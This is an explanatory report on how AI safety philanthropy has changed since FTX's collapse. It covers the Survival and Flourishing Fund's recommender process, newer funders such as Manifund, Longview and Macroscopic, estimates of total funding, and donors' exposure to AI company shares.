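In some ways Coefficient Giving now works more like the Future Fund did. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and staff actively look for founders. Coefficient Giving has far more experience and a larger staff than the Future Fund had, but it also makes much larger grants. Its grant to Resolution is more than ten times the size of the Future Fund's largest known grant.

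Coefficient Giving is also planning around future donations from others, as it did in 2022 when it counted on tens of billions of dollars from FTX. It expects new philanthropists to enter the field, partly because of fortunes made in AI, and wants organisations to be large enough to use their donations well. It acknowledges that nobody knows how much they will give or when.

An organisation that expands too early would depend on Coefficient Giving to keep paying its larger staff. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double what it had received over the previous four years. The Epoch and Redwood grants together come to about $58 million a year. Redwood will need more money by about 2028, and Epoch by about 2029.

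## Other funders since 2022: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund and newer donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund more than doubled its giving in the year after FTX failed, and several small funders opened at about the same time. New donors have since brought much larger sums. But Coefficient Giving's share of the funding still rose from roughly half in 2022 to about three-quarters in 2025.

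### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that Jaan Tallinn had given to another charity. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects and assesses applications while its donors pay for the grants. Tallinn made his money from Skype, cryptocurrency and early investments in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic.

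A group of outside recommenders assesses the applications by drawing curves rather than voting. Each recommender draws one for every applicant, showing how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. A computer then works out how each recommender would allocate a given budget.

Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide between a research lab and a training course. She values the first dollar for the lab at 10 and the first dollar for the course at 6, and each value falls by 2 for every $100,000 the recipient gets. On her own, she would give $250,000 to the lab and $50,000 to the course. Another dollar would then be worth 5 in either place, so she would have no reason to move any money.

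A second recommender has $100,000 and cares only about the course. The two take turns, each giving a little at a time to whatever they currently value most. His $100,000 goes to the course, so the first recommender now values the next dollar to the course at 4 instead of 6, and she gives her whole $300,000 to the lab. Neither had to guess what the other would do. Mowshowitz (2026) describes this turn-taking in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, which covers a newer platform that uses the same method, and says that people could game it a little, but not without others noticing.

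The donor also draws a curve for each recommender, showing how valuable the donor thinks it would be to let that recommender allocate more money. Tallinn was the only donor in 2025, and he could adjust the final amounts.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders took part that year. Six worked on the main track and three on each of two smaller tracks, "fairness" and "freedom". The freedom track focused on ways to stop AI from concentrating power. The fund had expected that track's three recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the six on the main track.

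An applicant can do well if one recommender is enthusiastic and the rest are indifferent. All of AI Safety Camp's $200,000 in 2025 came from the freedom track, as did $1.56 million of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. To balance this, the fund created an artificial recommender whose curves averaged everyone else's. That recommender's allocations totaled $3.58 million, including most of the $919,000 for FAR.AI.

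Applicants can receive a faster "speculation grant" before the full round finishes, which the fund later subtracts from its final recommendation. If the speculation grant is larger, they keep the difference. The Center for AI Safety received $433,911 this way in 2025, although the final recommendation was $289,000.

About $9.7 million of the fund's 2025 recommendations, or 28%, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted a pledge in place of an ordinary grant scored better in the calculation. The fund hoped this would bring in other donors and make recipients less dependent on it, but a group that can't find other donors gets less than the amount recommended.

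The recommenders have also had more good applicants to choose from. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applications as a recommender in 2021. By 2025, many of the good applicants were growing beyond what the fund could support, and he didn't have time to investigate them all seriously. The twelve recommenders were each helping to allocate nearly $3 million on average.

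### From $18 million to $64 million

The yearly totals below cover all causes and combine rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* with the two latest announcements.

| Year | Expected giving | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $19.4M | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1M | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3M | Two rounds, with $9.6M from Lightspeed Grants |
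| 2024 | $24.0M | A main round and $4.1M for safety features in AI hardware |
| 2025 | $34.9M | One round with three tracks |
| 2026 | $63.6M | Main round only |

The fund gave more in 2023, when grantees most needed it. Even without Lightspeed, which had its own application process, its giving rose 81% from 2022.

The lower figure for 2024 doesn't mean Tallinn was giving less to charity overall. In 2020 he had promised to give at least the value of 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether every year for five years, using each year's lowest price. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which made the minimum $42 million, and he gave $51 million. Less than half of that can have gone through the fund's 2024 rounds. The pledge also meant that his minimum fell whenever ether did, which is a drawback when other donors are losing money on cryptocurrency too.

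The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds in 2026, but the main round alone came to $63.6 million, largely because it had a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz. The published recommendations add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz and $34 million from Tallinn, including his matching pledges. Tallinn's part was about the same as his total for 2025, so without Moskovitz the main round would hardly have grown.

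The largest sum from Moskovitz, just over $3 million, was for Lightcone, which Good Ventures had stopped funding in 2024. It is about a year of Lightcone's budget. Giving through independent recommenders may have made the grant easier, since his own staff did not have to choose it, but he could presumably have declined it.

AI Safety Camp was recommended for $255,000 in the same round, including a $28,000 matching pledge. By coincidence, it had frozen the same amount after FTX's collapse.

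### Mostly direct work

About $29.4 million of the fund's 2025 recommendations, or 86%, went to organisations working on AI. The exact figure should lie between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, depending on how one counts organisations that also work on something else. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, and the rest went to other subjects, including forecasting, fertility and longevity.

Nearly all the grants were for general support, so the recipient list allows only a rough split between direct hazard work and capacity-building. Thirteen recipients, including Lightcone, the training programme MATS, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, mainly do capacity-building and were due a total of $4.8 million. Another five, including FAR.AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, combine research or policy work with substantial training, events or advice and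 were due $2.5 million.

That leaves $22 million to $25 million for direct work on AI, three to five times as much as for capacity-building. In the Future Fund's public list, capacity-building exceeded direct work by about four to one. A grantee that FTX had paid to run retreats or student groups therefore couldn't expect Tallinn's fund to replace that funding, even though the fund was growing.

"Direct work" here includes a lot of policy and advocacy. The two largest recommendations were $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute. Tallinn's published priorities include liability laws, limits on training runs and a global off switch. A university researcher with a technical project might have been a better fit for the Future Fund.

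### Manifund and the funders of 2023

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, kept the Future Fund's idea of giving outside individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets. It can pay for a project within days. Its main change was to make everything public, including who chose each grant and why. It also gave regrantors more freedom than the Future Fund, whose staff had checked every recommendation.

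Manifund planned to regrant about $2 million in 2023, a fiftieth of what the Future Fund had set aside for its regrantors. It distributed around $3 million in the first half of 2026. Ordinary donors can also give through the site, as they did when AI Safety Camp appealed for money.

Publishing the reasons for a grant lets other donors copy a good decision or challenge a bad one before much money is at stake. It could also make regrantors more cautious. Someone who privately thinks an unknown student is worth risking $10,000 on may not want to defend that opinion in public, or to explain later why the grant failed.

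Lightspeed Grants gave much more than Manifund in 2023. Lightcone ran it, and Tallinn was its main donor. Lightspeed had planned to distribute $5 million, but it received about 600 applications and recommended $9.62 million in grants. It doesn't appear to have run another round.

The Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to several donors with one form, attracted about 500 applications. By late 2023 it was unclear whether the network was still active. The Foresight Institute started an AI safety fund worth a little over $1 million a year. The institute is still operating, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.1 million for it in 2026, though for general support rather than specifically for the AI safety fund.

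Two other funders from 2023 have lasted. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, set up by a former BlackRock portfolio manager to make urgent grants, has raised $30 million over three years. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announced a $10 million fund for safety research in October 2023, and that fund was still making grants in 2025.

None of these funders could replace the Future Fund, and some of their money wasn't new. If Lightspeed had never existed, Tallinn might have given the millions he gave through it through his existing fund instead.

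### How much did the field lose?

The usual way to estimate total philanthropy for AI safety is to add up the relevant grants in the main funders' databases, but this can count the same money twice. If Open Philanthropy gives $100 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which then gives it to a researcher, the two databases show $200 in grants, but the researcher has only $100. The money should count once, either when the first donor gives it or when the last funder passes it on.

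Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, so counting both that grant and everything the fund paid out would overstate the total. Speculation grants cause a similar problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already paid some of the grants that Lightspeed recommended in 2023, so it had to adjust its totals for recommendations and payments separately.

The figures below are rough because the sources use different definitions. They exclude money from governments and most individual donors, as well as what AI companies spent on their own safety teams, an estimated $32 million in 2023.

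| Year | Approximate total | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $65M | Estimated from the trend since 2019 |
| 2022 | $110M | Open Philanthropy $58M, Future Fund $32M, Survival and Flourishing Fund up to $18M |
| 2023 | $80M | Open Philanthropy $46M, Survival and Flourishing Fund $30M |
| 2024 | $220M | Open Philanthropy $168M, Longview up to $30M, Survival and Flourishing Fund $19M |
| 2025 | $470M | Coefficient Giving $351M, Longview $60M, Macroscopic about $30M, Survival and Flourishing Fund $29M |

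The 2021 figure is calculated from $40 million in 2019 and an assumed rise of about $13 million a year. For 2022, Open Philanthropy's $58 million is a yearly average of its five largest AI grants over 18 months. This average excludes the smaller grants but includes a very large one for a policy centre. The totals for 2022 and 2023 also include a few million dollars from the Long-Term Future Fund.

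On these figures, funding fell by about $30 million in 2023, close to what the Future Fund had given to AI safety before August 2022. The match is partly luck because the 2022 total is rough. A July 2023 forecast was also for a fall of about 30%, although others thought it underestimated Open Philanthropy's spending.

But people in the field had expected more than a repeat of 2022. The Future Fund gave its $32 million in about six months. At that rate it would have given $64 million in 2023, so the gap between the funding people planned for and what they got was probably closer to $60 million than $30 million.

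The total for 2024 was about twice the total for 2022. Some of the increase comes from a change in definition, because Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 include security and field-building that earlier estimates may have left out. But growth since 2023 is far too large for this to explain all of it.

Estimates of total giving in effective altruism have had the same problems. The forum post *historical ea funding data 2025 update* (2025) first found a steady decline since 2022. Readers pointed out that it omitted several funders and that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The decline disappeared when more data was added, and the post withdrew some of its conclusions.

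Between 2022 and 2024, giving to longtermist causes fell by 13% in the original data, while giving to "meta" work, which supports the movement itself, fell by 21%. This fits the idea that general capacity-building had more trouble getting funded after FTX collapsed, but it isn't strong evidence, because including the missing funders might change both figures.

### The money that arrived in 2025 and 2026

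Longview Philanthropy, which received the Future Fund's largest known grant, mainly advises wealthy donors. It directed more than $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Its total since 2018 rose from $89 million to $266 million in the six months to June 2026.

Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. It is interested in preventing AI misuse and in how advanced AI systems could cooperate, and it usually finds its own grantees. It has also worked with the Astralis Foundation on *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for projects on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. The call offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, with final decisions promised within eight weeks.

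Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, started a $10 million programme for AI safety science. Most of Schmidt Sciences' AI funding goes to other work, such as using AI in research.

The OpenAI Foundation could eventually give far more than any of these funders. It owns a large stake in OpenAI and planned to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026. Its interests include life sciences and the economic effects of AI as well as the safety of AI models, so it is hard to say how much will reach the groups that FTX used to fund.

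Employees of AI companies are another likely source of funding. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated that the next wave would be $40 billion a year and would depend on two stock market listings. That is about forty times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Even if employees become that rich, they may not give at that rate, and many will support other causes.

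Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in 2026 as an attempt to prepare for new donors. The platform lets anyone giving at least $100,000 a year use the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, either by following the platform's evaluators or by bringing their own. Habryka argues that giving away a fortune well is difficult because applicants have an incentive to exaggerate and a new foundation takes years to build. The first round was expected to distribute about $20 million, with initial money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others.

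Mowshowitz strongly recommends the platform, but he is also one of its evaluators, who receive 2% of the money they direct. The platform takes another 3%. On $20 million, the two fees would come to $1 million, which may be reasonable if the platform saves donors from hiring their own staff.

### FAR.AI and its several funders

The research group FAR.AI has benefited from having more funders to choose from. In 2025 it secured commitments of $30 million or more, mainly from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund.

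According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the group planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to start a team on technical questions in AI policy. It also planned to train at least 20 fellows a year and hold three large workshops a year, up from two. FAR.AI argued that having several funders would protect its independence and help it survive changes in funding.

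FAR.AI didn't publish how much each funder gave, and its list of funders may make its income look more diverse than it was. One funder on the list, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had itself received tens of millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation for 2025 was $919,000, about 3% of the total, and most of it was a matching pledge. In the fund's 2026 round, Moskovitz supplied $771,000 of the $875,000 recommended for FAR.AI.

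Different funders sometimes give out money from the same donor. FAR.AI probably would have survived losing any of its smaller funders, but we can't tell from the announcement whether it could have survived losing Coefficient Giving.

### One funder's growing share

By the rough totals above, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) provided a little over half of AI safety philanthropy in 2022, 58% in 2023 and about 75% in 2025. Including several smaller funders would lower the 2025 figure to around 70%.

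Coefficient Giving's share of 2026 funding depends mostly on what is counted. It expected to commit more than $1 billion. Its share would be about three-quarters if Longview gave nothing after June, and about two-thirds if Longview kept up its pace. A large contribution to AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation would reduce the share further.

Coefficient Giving now also handles money from other donors, so its share of funding overstates the share that comes from Moskovitz and Tuna through it, but Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. An applicant can now approach more grantmakers with differing opinions than in 2022. This helps if one of them dislikes a project, but much less if the main donor loses his fortune or changes his mind about AI.

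### Could the donors lose their money together?

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and their main competitors would lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, were heavily exposed to AI.

One person who replied thought the chance was "not that low". Claude had given them an estimate of 10%, and they would have guessed higher. Another had heard from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, but wasn't sure this was true. If it is, donors with no AI shares would suffer too.

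Tallinn's exposure seems large. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Shapira, a recommender in that year's round, enjoyed the irony of using profits from AI to reduce its dangers.

The case is weaker for Tuna and Moskovitz. Their stake in Anthropic was worth about $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Moskovitz's personal fortune held another $11 billion, and their foundation about $10 billion. An 80% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost them $400 million, or about 2% of their wealth. They own no part of OpenAI.

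But Moskovitz has also held a lot of Meta shares, and Meta is spending heavily on AI. Donors can also lose wealth at the same time without owning the same company, as happened in 2022.

Another of Chen's respondents thought this might not matter much, because if AI development had stalled, researchers would have more time and fewer new systems to test, so money for AI safety would be worth less. But Chen suggested that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Safety donors would then lose their wealth while AI continued to advance, perhaps at a company less interested in safety.

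Even if AI progress really slowed, grantees would still need money to pay the staff they have hired during the boom. FAR.AI, for example, planned to double its research team in a year. A sudden fall in donations could force it to lay off people who would be hard to replace when progress resumed.

A fall in AI shares would still be less damaging than FTX's collapse in that grantees would probably keep the money they had already received, because an honest donor whose shares lose value doesn't usually go bankrupt. Donors can also protect themselves by selling. Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, according to Chen, so its early investors and employees can sell their shares, although they often have to wait some months after a listing. Tuna and Moskovitz had already moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of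 interest.

Small donors are probably the least exposed to AI shares. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 of them in 2025, about 0.3% of that year's funding for AI safety.
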